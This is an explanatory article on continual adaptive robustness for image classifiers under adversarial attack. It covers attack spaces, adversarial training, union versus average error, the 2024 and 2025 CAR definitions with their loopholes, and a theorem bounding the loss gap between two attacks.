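# Keeping robustness to known attacks while recovering from new ones: continual adaptive robustness

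## Attack types and defences that are fixed at deployment

Continual adaptive robustness is a standard for machine-learning models that people will deliberately try to fool. It requires a defender to keep a model accurate against known attacks and to repair it within a set time when someone invents a new one. Dai, Xiang and colleagues introduced the term in *Position* (2024). For the decade before that, researchers had mostly judged a defence more simply, by training one model, releasing it, and measuring how well it withstood an attack agreed on beforehand. Nearly all of the newer standard's vocabulary comes from the older one.

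An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A person comparing the two pictures sees no change, as the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* recounts.

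Goodfellow and colleagues computed the noise from the gradient of the model's loss, the number that training reduces. For every pixel value, the gradient shows whether raising or lowering that value makes the answer worse. They moved each value by 0.007 in the worse direction, a step about as large as the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. They argued that such small changes have a large effect because neural networks behave much like weighted sums. If a sum has n inputs with weights of average size m, and an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, which is large in most images, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε.

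### Attack types, attack spaces and strength

An attack type is a family of changes that an attacker may make, such as small changes to pixel values or slight warps of the picture. Its strength sets how far the attacker may go. Together they fix the attack space, which is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may choose from for a given original. For the attack type called ℓ2 at a strength of 0.5, Dai and colleagues write the space as

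T(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ 0.5 }

Here x is the original image and x′ is an altered one. The double bars stand for the distance between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The attack space is then a ball of radius 0.5 around x.

CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that most of this research uses, stores each image as 3,072 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change one number by 0.5, or all of them by about 0.009 each. The ℓ∞ attack type caps the change to any single number, usually at 8/255, or about 0.031. Each type allows changes that the other forbids. Changing every number by 0.031 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget, while changing a single number by 0.5 exceeds the ℓ∞ cap. A warp that moves a sharp edge sideways by one pixel can exceed both limits,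 since the numbers along the edge change sharply. Researchers have also built attacks from colour shifts, JPEG compression, simulated weather and patches that cover a small region, and nobody has a formula for every change that would leave a person's interpretation of the picture the same.

An attack space is different from the procedure that an attacker uses to search it. Finding the worst change in the space exactly is infeasible, so attackers approximate it. The usual method, projected gradient descent, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the result back into the attack space if it has left, and repeats. This search can miss the worst change and so make a defence look more robust than it is. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, recall that many early defences lost their claimed robustness once somebody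 searched harder. In those cases the attack space had stayed the same, but the original measurement had overestimated robustness. A new attack type is a different problem, because the defender may have measured robustness correctly but over a set of changes that didn't include the attacker's.

### Four ways of counting errors

Clean error is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets wrong. Robust error is the share it gets wrong when the attacker picks the worst allowed change for each input. There are two common ways to combine results across several attack types. Average error is the mean of the robust errors, one per attack. Union error is the share of inputs on which at least one of the attacks succeeds, which is equivalent to letting the attacker choose the best attack for each input. In each case, accuracy is one minus error.

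The difference is easy to see with an invented model, five inputs and two attacks.

| Input | Unaltered | Pixel changes | Spatial warp | Attacker picks either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% |

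Average accuracy over the two attacks is 70%, but union accuracy is 40%, because the attacks succeed on different inputs and an attacker who can use either one succeeds on all of them. Union accuracy is also lower than the model's 60% accuracy against the warp, the more damaging of the two attacks. Published scores use all of these measures, and a model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the others. Union error still favours the defender in one respect, because it excludes attacks that apply both a warp and a colour shift to the same image. Dai and colleagues define a separate error for such combinations.

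### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which alternates between two steps. The trainer first searches the attack space around each training image for the change that raises the loss most. The trainer then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on those altered images, keeping the correct labels. As a formula, with θ for the weights, M for the model, ℓ for the loss and (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the training images and labels, the goal is

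min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over x′ in T(xᵢ) of ℓ(M(x′), yᵢ) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the defender solves the outer minimisation. The loop has to repeat because each weight update changes which altered images cause the highest loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version with a one-step search on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still got 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked digits wrong, depending on the kind of noise, so the benefit came from searching for the worst change. But the formula contains T, the attack space, so the defender has to name the attack before training begins. The procedure doesn't reward the model for resisting anything outside T.

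### The static game

Dai and colleagues describe this approach as a game between a defender and an attacker who both know the attack space T. The defender picks a defence algorithm, such as adversarial training on T. The attacker may study this algorithm before picking a procedure for searching T. The defender then runs the algorithm on the training data and deploys the single resulting model, and the attacker uses the procedure to alter fresh test inputs. The defender wins if, with high probability, the model's robust error is at most a threshold δ_r and its clean error is at most a threshold δ_c.

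The clean threshold δ_c usually has to be smaller than the robust one, because users tolerate far fewer mistakes on ordinary inputs than on attacked ones, and defences tend to lower clean accuracy as they increase robustness. If the two thresholds were equal, the clean one would be redundant against an ideal attacker, since an unaltered image lies inside its own ℓ2 ball and clean error therefore cannot exceed robust error.

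Most published defences address only one attack type. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, the field's standard leaderboard, that are ranked on ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 and 20 that are ranked on ℓ2 attacks at 0.5. The obvious way to attack one of these models is to use a different attack type.

### Training on several known attacks

One response is to train on more types of attack, with the goal of what researchers call multiattack robustness. The defender still knows every attack in advance. Maini and colleagues compared three training methods for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ types (ℓ1 adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes). One method runs a separate search for each type and trains on the result with the highest loss; another trains on all the results. Their own method, multi steepest descent, combines the searches. At every small step it tries a move of each type, keeps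 the one that raises the loss most, and continues from there. It reached a union accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with at most 40.6% for the other two.

According to *RAMP* (2024), training on the worst attack gives good union accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, while training on the average has roughly the opposite effect. Progress since then has been modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which combines several specialised sub-networks, reports a union accuracy of 39.65% over the same three attack types on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, against 35.84% for multi steepest descent. Its clean accuracy is 73.58%, so an attacker who can choose among three rather similar attacks still makes the model misclassify almost half of the images it would otherwise get right.

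Compute limits how far a defender can extend the list, since searching every attack space at every training step multiplies the computation needed. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) worked with 21 attacks but searched only one per step, chosen according to how much recent training on it had improved robustness to the whole set. Starting from a CIFAR-10 model already trained against ℓ∞ attacks, they raised weighted average robust accuracy from 33.5% to 51.8%. A rival method that searched all 21 spaces at every step reached 52.1% but took about twenty times as long. The computation therefore looks manageable for a list of this length. However, the 51.8% is an average, and the five-input table shows how much an average can hide.

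### Aiming at attacks nobody has named

The other approach is to make a model resist attack types that its training never included, rather than listing attacks in advance. Researchers call this unforeseen attack robustness. Some train against an approximation of all the changes a human would not notice, using a distance measure that matches human perception more closely than pixel differences do. Others add a training penalty for large changes in the model's response to small input changes of any kind.

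*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) describes both responses in the same terms by separating the attacks that the defender may use in training from those that appear in the test. The defender has full knowledge when the two sets match and partial knowledge when they only partly overlap. The researchers consider partial knowledge the realistic case for images, since people will keep inventing attacks.

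They then tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks, made up of nine attack types at 20 strengths each. No model had trained on the full set. Their score, the competitiveness ratio, is a model's accuracy under an attack divided by the accuracy of a reference network they trained on that attack, multiplied by 100. This adjusts for some attacks being hard for any model. The best defence averaged 67.76 across the attacks. The highest score any defence achieved on its own worst attack was 3.30.

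The 2024 paper by Dai and colleagues restates this as 3.3% robustness, which is slightly imprecise. Since the reference network's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a ratio of 3.30 means the model classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under that attack. Random guessing among ten classes would get 10%. The figure is also for one attack applied to every image, and an attacker who could choose a different attack for each image would do at least as well.

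Much of the loss in robustness came from attacks that move pixels. Against elastic warps, the best average ratio of any model was 38.48. The field's usual remedies did not improve the worst case. Adding a million synthetic training images raised a model's average ratio but left its worst-case ratio about the same. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio, and the researchers traced the drop to elastic warps, the only attack type on which the worst-case ratio did not improve. It seems that a model can get better at resisting most attacks while getting worse at resisting one, which an attacker could then exploit.

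It is hard to tell whether any defence has since beaten 3.30. Wang and colleagues compared their method with four entries from the benchmark, but they reported average ratios, and their best, 61.87, is below that of the 2023 leader. The union scores in *Robust CurveMoE* do not cover warps or colour shifts. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, ranks worst-case robustness across many attacks as the field's most significant open gap and still names the 2023 benchmark as the closest anyone has come to closing it. This is weak evidence that 3.30 is still the best score, and a better result may well exist. The 2023 score is most useful for explaining why some researchers stopped expecting one fixed model to cope with every future attack.

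### After the game is lost

Suppose the defender of the five-input model can tolerate a robust error of 25%. Against pixel changes the error is 20%, so the defender wins. Then somebody discovers the spatial warp. Error under the warp alone is 40% and union error is 60%, so the defender loses a game that includes the warp. Dai and colleagues point out that, under the rules, the defender can then only start a new game with a different defence algorithm. The result is the same whether a company repairs its model by the next morning or leaves it broken for a year. The rules also include no credit for preserving the old model's resistance to pixel changes during the repair.

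That resistance is at risk from forgetting, in which a model loses robustness to earlier attacks when a defender trains it on later ones. Wang and colleagues attribute forgetting mainly to drift in the model's weights. Training on the new attack can move the weights out of the region where the model withstood the old ones.

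## The definition: two error bounds and a recovery window

Continual adaptive robustness extends the static game past deployment. The defender releases a sequence of models, the list of possible attacks can grow, and the error the defender may allow on an attack depends on how recently it appeared. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) calls the static game's single round of training the "one-shot assumption".

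The new game has three published versions. Dai and colleagues (2024) define two: adversarial resilience, the broader goal, and continual adaptive robustness (CAR), a simplification they consider practical. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) restates CAR more compactly, then tests a defence for it. The versions share the same general idea, but a repair can succeed under one and fail under another.

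The model in use at time t is h_t, and L(h, K) is the robust error of a model h on a set of attacks K. The strict bound on that error is δ_known, and the looser bound that applies while an attack is new is δ_unknown. In the 2024 paper, these bounds are δ_k and δ_u. The defender has a recovery window, Δt, to get from the looser bound back to the strict one. As in the static game, δ_c is the bound on clean error.

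### Who knows which attacks

In the static game, both players know the same attack space. The CAR game of 2024 gives each player a separate knowledge set that changes with time. K_attacker(t) holds the attack spaces that the attacker may use at time t. K_defender(t) holds the attack spaces whose formulas the defender knows at time t. The defender's set can grow but not shrink, since the defender doesn't forget attacks.

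Dai and colleagues describe three events that might follow a model's release. If a research group publishes a new attack, it enters K_attacker and K_defender at the same time. If an adversary finds a new attack and keeps it secret, it enters only K_attacker. If the company's own security team finds one, it enters only K_defender.

Knowing an attack's formula helps a defender a great deal, because adversarial training needs only the formula and the labelled images the defender already has.

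### The CAR game

The moves come in the same order as in the static game, but the defence algorithm now produces models over time: at each t it outputs h_t from the training data and the earlier models, using whatever attacks are in K_defender(t). The attacker picks search procedures for each time, all of which must stay within the attack spaces in K_attacker(t). The defender wins if, with high probability, these conditions hold:

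- **Clean error.** At every time t, the clean error of h_t is at most δ_c.
- **Attacker ahead.** If K_attacker(t) contains an attack space that K_defender(t) does not cover, then L(h_t, K_attacker(t′)) ≤ δ_unknown.
- **Recent discovery.** If a new attack space entered K_defender at time t′, and t is within Δt of t′, then L(h_t, K_defender(t′)) ≤ δ_unknown.
- **All other times.** L(h_t, K_defender(t)) ≤ δ_known, where δ_known ≤ δ_unknown.

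The attacker-ahead condition refers to a time t′ without defining it. The sensible reading is that t′ is the present, t, so the bound covers the secret attack along with the others. On that reading, the defender has to keep error within δ_unknown even under an attack it doesn't know about. It has no deadline for doing better, because Δt starts only when the attack enters K_defender.

The last two conditions apply to the model's error on attacks in the defender's set. If the security team finds an attack that no outsider knows about, the team must still reduce the model's error on that attack to δ_known within Δt.

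The bound δ_unknown applies from the moment a new attack arrives, when the defender is still using a model trained without it. The defender therefore needs some robustness to unforeseen attacks before the first new one appears. How much depends on which attacks might come. The best worst-case score on the 2023 benchmark is 3.30, so a defender who had to allow for any attack in that collection would need to set δ_unknown at about 0.97, which is too loose to rule out much.

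### Adversarial resilience, and what CAR assumes away

The resilience game has no defender knowledge set, K_defender. The defender isn't given a formula for a new attack and has to learn about it from the inputs that arrive while the model is in use. Dai and colleagues say that this is the main difference from CAR and that the goals are otherwise the same. Removing K_defender from the CAR conditions gives an outline of resilience. Clean error stays within δ_c. When a new attack enters K_attacker, the looser bound applies for a period Δt, and after that the strict bound applies to every attack in K_attacker. The recovery window opens when the attacker gains the attack, whether or not the defender has noticed.

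Their examples show why this goal is appealing. If someone fools a face-recognition login by, say, changing the lighting, the operator wants to detect the breach quickly and stop the same trick from working again. The same applies to a filter for harmful posts, a watermark detector, or a language model that users have learned to jailbreak.

It is much less clear how the operator would do this, since the operator has only a log of images, some of which may be attacks.

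Adversarial training lowers the loss with respect to the correct label, but inputs that arrive in use are unlabelled. The model's own answer can't replace the label because the attacker has corrupted it. The clean original is also missing, which rules out defences that compare the model's responses to the altered and unaltered images. Dai and colleagues suggest that a detector could flag suspicious inputs for a person to label, or that a generative model could reconstruct the original, but they add that either model would itself have to withstand attack.

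The defender also has to detect an attack before starting a repair. Training on inputs received during use then creates a risk of poisoning, in which an attacker sends inputs designed to make the updated model worse. Later experiments test this directly. Even if all these problems were solved, the defender would want to learn from a handful of examples, while adversarial training usually needs a great many.

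CAR avoids these difficulties by assuming that the defender has the formula. The defender can then generate any number of labelled attacks from clean training images, and the update does not use inputs from users, so they cannot poison it. Dai and colleagues defend this simplification by pointing out that a CAR game can represent all three events above.

That defence works best for published attacks, where the formula is released with the attack. The CAR game can represent an attack that an adversary keeps secret, but it doesn't model how the attack gets from K_attacker into K_defender. Somebody has to notice the failures and work out what family of changes caused them, which may take most of the effort. Doing well under CAR shows that a defence can recover once that family has been identified.

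Other researchers have chosen settings between the two. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) gives the defender only a few examples from each new attack. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* similarly argues that work on continual adversarial training often assumes abundant adversarial data at every stage.

### The 2025 definition

Dai and colleagues reduced the two knowledge sets to one in 2025. Each attack P has a time T(P) at which the defender discovers it, and the knowledge set holds everything discovered so far:

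K(t) = { P : T(P) ≤ t }

They measure performance by union error over this set. A defence algorithm achieves CAR if, for all t > 0:

- when some attack P has T(P) < t and t − T(P) < Δt, L(h_t, K(t)) ≤ δ_unknown;
- otherwise, L(h_t, K(t)) ≤ δ_known.

The bounds must satisfy 0 < δ_known < δ_unknown. The researchers draw three goals from the definition: good robustness when no new attack has appeared recently, some immediate robustness to a new attack, and a quick return to the stricter bound. Cianfarani, a co-author of the paper, repeats the definition unchanged in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago.

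Taken literally, the first line has a small error. At the moment of discovery, t equals T(P), so the new attack already belongs to K(t), but the condition T(P) < t is not yet true. The strict bound then applies at that moment to an attack the defender has just heard of. Replacing T(P) < t with T(P) ≤ t fixes this, and everything below uses the corrected form.

| | Adversarial resilience (2024) | CAR game (2024) | CAR definition (2025) |
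|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender learns from | Inputs met in use | The attack's formula | The attack's formula |
| Knowledge sets | The attacker's | The attacker's and the defender's | The defender's |
| When the window opens | The attacker gains the attack | The defender learns of it | The defender learns of it |
| Bound on error under a secret attack | δ_unknown, then δ_known after Δt | δ_unknown, with no deadline | None |
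| Bound on clean error | δ_c | δ_c | None |
| How to combine attacks | Left open | Left open | Union error |

The 2025 definition has no separate bound on clean error, but if the attack spaces contain the unaltered image, clean error can't exceed robust error, so a defender who meets δ_known keeps clean error within it too. If δ_known is 0.30, however, the model can still get 30% of ordinary photographs wrong, and inside the recovery window the implied limit rises to δ_unknown. A company could meet the 2025 definition with an emergency update that its ordinary users would find intolerable and that would fail under the 2024 game.

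### Average, union and composed error

In the 2024 versions, whoever sets up the game chooses L, and Dai and colleagues give formulas for three options. They consider union error and composed error more realistic for security, because an attacker will keep exploiting any weakness and can often apply several changes to one image.

As the set of attacks grows, the choice affects whether the defender has to respond to a new attack, because each new attack counts for less in the average. Suppose a model has an error of 0.25 under each of nine known attacks and 0.75 under a new, tenth attack. Its average error over the ten attacks is 0.30. If δ_known is 0.30, the defender meets the strict bound under average scoring without changing anything, even though the model misclassifies three in four images under the new attack.

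Under union scoring, the error would be at least 0.75, and the defender would have to act. Union error has the opposite tendency because, for a given model, it can only stay level or rise when an attack is added to the set. A fixed δ_known therefore becomes harder to meet as new attacks are discovered. Holding union error to 0.30 over ten different attacks is a much greater achievement than holding it to 0.30 over two. Neither paper adjusts the bounds for this, and whether a defender can meet them indefinitely is a theoretical question.

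Composed error lets the attacker apply a sequence of attacks to the same image, each starting from the result of the last. If the set has k attacks, the sequence has k steps, and the formula allows the same attack to appear more than once. Adding a new attack to the set can therefore strengthen an old one. With only an ℓ2 attack of strength 0.5 in the set, the attacker can move an image by up to 0.5. If a colour shift is added, the attacker can take two steps and use the ℓ2 attack for both, moving the image by up to 1.0. To score combinations without this side effect, a tester would have to limit each attack to one use.

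### Knowledge sets that never change

The older kinds of robustness are special cases of the 2024 game in which nobody discovers anything.

| Kind of robustness | Defender's set | Attacker's set | Condition that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, one attack | One attack, constant | The same | L ≤ δ_known at all times |
| Multiattack | Several attacks, constant | The same | L ≤ δ_known at all times |
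| Unforeseen attack | Constant | Constant, with changes that the defender's set lacks | L ≤ δ_unknown at all times |

If the two sets are equal and constant, the attacker never has an attack the defender doesn't know and there are no recent discoveries, so only the strict bound and the clean-error bound apply. This is the static game, with δ_known replacing its single robust-error threshold δ_r. In unforeseen attack robustness, the attacker always has an attack the defender doesn't know. The defender never learns it, so the recovery window never starts and the looser bound always applies.

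The 2025 definition covers the static and multiattack cases but, strictly speaking, not the unforeseen one, because K(t) excludes any attack the defender never discovers. The definition tests unforeseen robustness only at the start of each window, when the new attack is used against the old model.

These special cases also suggest two simple strategies for the full game, which Dai and colleagues use to explain the trade-offs between the bounds. One is to retrain from scratch on all known attacks whenever K(t) grows. This requires a long Δt, and Cianfarani points out that the necessary window lengthens as the set grows. The other is to train one model for unforeseen robustness and never update it. Recovery then takes no time, but δ_known has to be high because no such model does well against a wide range of attacks.

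### An interim patch

An example with dates shows how the conditions work and where they are weaker than they look. The example, its numbers and the argument that follows are the writer's own.

A company sets δ_known at 0.30, δ_unknown at 0.60, δ_c at 0.10 and Δt at seven days. On day 0 it deploys an image classifier that resists small pixel changes, an attack the company has known about for years. On day 40 a research group publishes a new attack, a spatial warp. The company's engineers fine-tune the model on warped images alone and release the result on day 44. They know that this has reduced robustness to pixel changes somewhat, so they release a full repair on day 47.

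| Day | Model in use | Clean error | Error under pixel changes | Error under the warp | Union error | Bound on union error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Original | 0.06 | 0.25 | Not yet known | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 40 | Original | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 44 | Interim patch | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 47 | Full repair | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The company meets the 2025 definition every day. Day 47 is the first day on which seven full days have passed since the discovery, so the strict bound applies again. The full repair, released that day, meets this bound, but a release on day 48 would have been too late.

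On day 44, an attacker who has never heard of the warp is still using pixel changes. This attacker succeeded on 25% of images the day before, and the patch has raised that to 45%. The company had known about pixel changes since before deployment, and its strict bound for known attacks is 0.30. But inside the window the definition limits only union error, which is 0.52, below the limit of 0.60. The company could have let the error under pixel changes rise almost to 0.60 and still met the definition. The CAR game gives the same result, provided that K_defender(t′) means the set after the warp has entered it.

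Whether adversarial resilience forbids the patch depends on the meaning of t′, the time that determines which attacks count in the score. If t′ is the moment the new attack arrives, K_attacker(t′) contains both the pixel changes and the warp, the looser bound applies to their union, and the patch is allowed. If t′ is the last moment before the arrival, K_attacker(t′) contains only the earlier attacks, and a strict bound on that set would forbid the patch, since 0.45 exceeds 0.30.

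The wording of the CAR game supports the moment-of-arrival reading, because its recent-discovery condition ties t′ to the introduction of the new attack. The stated purpose of resilience supports the other reading. In their conclusion, Dai and colleagues ask for defences that are "robust against previously encountered attacks" and can be quickly updated against new ones. Cianfarani goes further, describing the aim of an update as improving robustness to the new attack "without degrading robustness to previously known attacks". The patch fails that standard, although it satisfies the formal definition given a page later in the same dissertation.

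### A stricter clause

The gap is easy to close by giving each attack its own clock. Let K_old(t) be the attacks that the defender has had time to absorb:

K_old(t) = { P in K(t) : t − T(P) ≥ Δt }

The defender must then satisfy all of the following at every time t:

- clean error of h_t ≤ δ_c
- L(h_t, K_old(t)) ≤ δ_known
- L(h_t, K(t)) ≤ δ_unknown

On day 44, K_old contains only the pixel changes, the error under them is 0.45, and the patch fails. On day 47, the warp enters K_old and the strict bound covers both attacks together, as in the 2025 definition. When no attacks have been discovered recently, K_old(t) and K(t) are the same set, and the stricter clause adds only the bound on clean error.

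This clause adds little burden when there is a single new attack. The original model already had to meet the looser bound on day 40, before anyone could have changed it, and it still meets the strict bound on pixel changes. The company can therefore always comply by leaving that model in place until the full repair is ready. The clause only rules out patches that gain robustness to the new attack by losing robustness to old ones, and never prevents an otherwise possible recovery from an isolated attack.

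Some of those patches might be worth having. If an image-warping tool has spread online and nearly all attackers are using it, cutting the error on warped images from 0.50 to 0.30 three days early could prevent more harm than it causes. A defender in that position would want the looser rule. The argument for the stricter rule is that defenders often know little about which attacks people are using, and more people usually know how to carry out an old attack than a new one.

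Even the stricter clause limits only overall error rates. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2025) reports that an update which improves both accuracy and robustness can still produce negative flips, meaning inputs that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. If, under attack, the old model fails on only the first 25 of 100 images and the new model on only the next 25, robust error stays at 0.25, and the clause does not capture the 25 images that used to be safe and no longer are. The paper adds non-regression constraints to training, which penalise negative flips directly. A company that has promised a customer that particular inputs will keep working would need something like this as well.

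### When attacks arrive faster than repairs

The 2025 definition applies the looser bound whenever any attack is recent. Suppose the company discovers a new attack on day 40 and another every five days after that. With a seven-day window, at least one attack is always less than a week old. As long as the discoveries continue, the strict bound doesn't return, and the definition allows union error over every known attack, including the pixel changes from before deployment, to stay at 0.60. The same happens whenever the gap between discoveries is at most Δt.

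Using a separate clock for each attack avoids this. On day 52, the newest attack dates from day 50 and gets the looser bound. The seven-day windows for the attacks from days 40 and 45 have ended, so the company must keep error on the union of those two attacks and the pixel changes at or below 0.30. This is harder than recovering from an isolated attack because the engineers have to finish one repair while starting the next, and they can no longer comply by leaving the old model unchanged.

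A related difficulty is deciding what counts as a new attack. Raising the ℓ2 budget from 0.5 to 1, for instance, creates a different attack space. In some of their experiments, Dai and colleagues fine-tune against larger budgets for a familiar attack type. That is reasonable, because a model can withstand the smaller budget and fail under the larger. But a security team could then keep the looser bound in force indefinitely by finding a slight variant of an old attack every week. A definition used in a contract or regulation would need either a rule for how different an attack must be to open a new window or separate clocks for different attacks.

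### When nobody has noticed the attack

T(P) is the time when the defender discovers an attack, which may be long after somebody has begun to use it. Suppose a private group worked out the warp on day 10 and used it for a month before the research group published it. If the repair dates are the same as before, then for 37 days, from day 10 to day 47, attackers had a method that the company had not fully defended against.

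Under the 2025 definition, the first 30 of those days don't count. The warp is not in K(t), so the company's measured union error is 0.25, although its true error against an attacker with both methods is 0.58. In the CAR game, the attacker-ahead condition covers those 30 days if t′ in that condition means the present. The company passes because 0.58 is below 0.60, and it would keep passing however long the attack stayed secret. Under adversarial resilience, the recovery window opens on day 10 and closes on day 17, and the company is then in breach until day 47.

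The 2025 choice has a practical advantage because discovery dates are on record. A company can't measure its error under an attack it doesn't know exists, so it can't check in real time whether it is meeting a bound that depends on K_attacker. A tester can check this in an experiment by holding some attacks back, and investigators can sometimes work out afterwards when an attack was first used.

The 2025 definition gives defenders a reason not to look for new attacks. A company that employs nobody to look for them and ignores outside reports will discover fewer, so its knowledge set will stay small and it will find the strict bound easier to meet than a competitor who searches hard. Anyone who claims to have met the definition therefore also needs to report how they look for new attacks and how long the attacks they found had already been in use.

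## What theory says about carrying robustness from one attack to another

Both CAR bounds depend on how a model trained against one attack behaves under another, either a new attack or an old one it may no longer be robust to. Theory offers some weak guarantees for both cases, and firmer results about what no defence can achieve.

### Logits and the gap between two attacks

In its final step, an image classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the largest logit. With ten classes, an image's logits are a point in ten-dimensional space. An attack changes the prediction by moving that point far enough that a different class has the largest logit.

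In 2025, Dai and colleagues used this picture to compare one model's losses under two attacks, adapting a 2023 result by Nern and colleagues. Here h(x) is the logits of image x, and C₁(x) and C₂(x) are the two attack spaces. L₁ and L₂ are the model's average losses when the attacker picks the worst change in each space, and attack 1 is the one with the higher loss. Their Theorem 3.1 puts an upper limit on L₁ − L₂, and the proof has three steps.

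**From all images to a sample.** For image xᵢ, let aᵢ be the altered version in C₁ with the highest loss and bᵢ the one in C₂. Let gᵢ be the size of the difference between those two losses, ignoring its sign. The gap L₁ − L₂ is at most the average of g over all the images that the model might meet. A tester can only measure n of them. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent numbers is likely to fall from the true average, if each number lies in a known range. If the loss always lies between 0 and M₂, so does gᵢ. Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the true average of g exceeds the sample average by at most

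D = M₂ √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

**From losses to logits.** If the loss is M₁-Lipschitz, moving the logits by a distance r changes the loss by at most M₁ × r, so gᵢ ≤ M₁ ‖h(aᵢ) − h(bᵢ)‖₂.

**From two attacks to each attack alone.** By the triangle inequality, the distance from h(aᵢ) to h(bᵢ) is at most the distance from h(aᵢ) to h(xᵢ), the logits of the unaltered image, plus the distance from h(xᵢ) to h(bᵢ). These two distances are at most r₁(xᵢ) and r₂(xᵢ) respectively, where rⱼ(x) is the furthest that attack j can move the logits, i.e. the maximum of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ over x′ in Cⱼ(x).

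Together the steps give the theorem:

L₁(h) − L₂(h) ≤ M₁ × (1/n) Σᵢ [ r₁(xᵢ) + r₂(xᵢ) ] + D

For 10,000 images, ρ = 0.05 and a maximum loss of 1, D is the square root of 3.69/20,000, or about 0.014. The published proof makes a small error in deriving this figure. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to the signed differences, which range from −M₂ to M₂, but uses only half that range. Using the full range would give 0.027. The theorem still holds as printed, because the proof can take the absolute value of each difference first, as above.

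### When the bound is informative

The theorem needs a bounded, Lipschitz loss. One such loss depends on the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. The loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 as the margin grows to √2, and stays at 0 for larger margins. For this loss, M₁ and M₂ both equal 1. Because this loss is never lower than the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one), any upper bound on its average also bounds the error rate.

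Suppose that, over 10,000 images, attack 1 can move a model's logits by 0.10 on average and attack 2 by 0.05. The gap between the losses under the two attacks is then at most 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.014 = 0.164. If the loss under attack 2 is 0.12, the loss and error under attack 1 are both at most 0.284, which is within a δ_known of 0.30.

Now suppose the average distances are 0.80 and 0.60. The bound is then 1.414. No gap can exceed 1 when the loss runs from 0 to 1, so the theorem is still true but gives the defender no information.

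Dai and colleagues also prove Corollary 3.2, which gives the same upper bound for a different gap, the union loss over both attacks minus the clean loss. This gap is closer to what CAR requires, since the 2025 definition bounds union error. The proof is the same except that the unaltered image replaces bᵢ. It establishes a slightly stronger result than the corollary states, because the bound can use the larger of the two distances for each image rather than their sum.

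The theorem itself allows a similar but more important simplification. Its r₂ term is redundant if C₂ contains the unaltered image, as an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball does. The loss under attack 2 then cannot be lower than the clean loss, so the gap between the two attacks is no larger than the gap between attack 1 and no attack, which r₁ alone controls.

This weakens the researchers' suggestion that making the logits less sensitive to either attack could narrow the gap, which is the basis for their proposed training penalty. Only the distance for the attack with the higher loss matters. When a new attack has just arrived, the higher-loss attack is usually the new one, whose formula the defender did not have during training. After fine-tuning on the new attack alone, it is often an old one. In both cases, the penalty acts on the attack used in training and shrinks the redundant term. The penalty may still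 work, because a model that responds less to one attack may also respond less to others, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

### What the theorem assumes

Neither of the usual losses meets both conditions. Cross-entropy, which most classifiers train on, is Lipschitz but has no maximum. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and point to the 0-1 loss as one with a maximum, but it isn't Lipschitz because it jumps from 0 to 1 when two logits swap places. For a fixed network and images with a limited range of pixel values, cross-entropy does have a maximum, but it may be high. If it were 20, D would rise from 0.014 to 0.27. A loss like the one in the example meets both conditions, though it is above zero for some correctly classified images, those on which the correct class has only a small lead.

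The sampling step assumes that the model was chosen without looking at the n images. This is false for training images, because training fits the weights to them, and the averages can look much better than they would on new images. The bound is valid on a held-out test set, but it gives only suggestive support for adding a penalty during training. Computing the bound also requires searching the attack spaces for r₁ and r₂, and if the search misses the largest movement, the result is too low to be a bound.

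A network can have a small gap and still perform badly. One that ignores its input and always outputs the same logits has r₁ = r₂ = 0 and identical losses under any two attacks, but with ten equally common classes it gets 90% of images wrong. In a less extreme case, dividing all of a network's logits by ten cuts both distances by a factor of ten without changing any of its answers. The losses in the example would then move closer together because most of them would move towards 1.

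The theorem's most serious limitation for CAR is that it applies to a single model, while forgetting is a change from one model to another. In the earlier example with dates, the interim patch narrowed the gap between the errors under the two attacks from 0.25 to 0.15, even though the model became less robust to pixel changes. Dai and colleagues say in an appendix that their results do not extend to comparisons between the initial model and the fine-tuned one.

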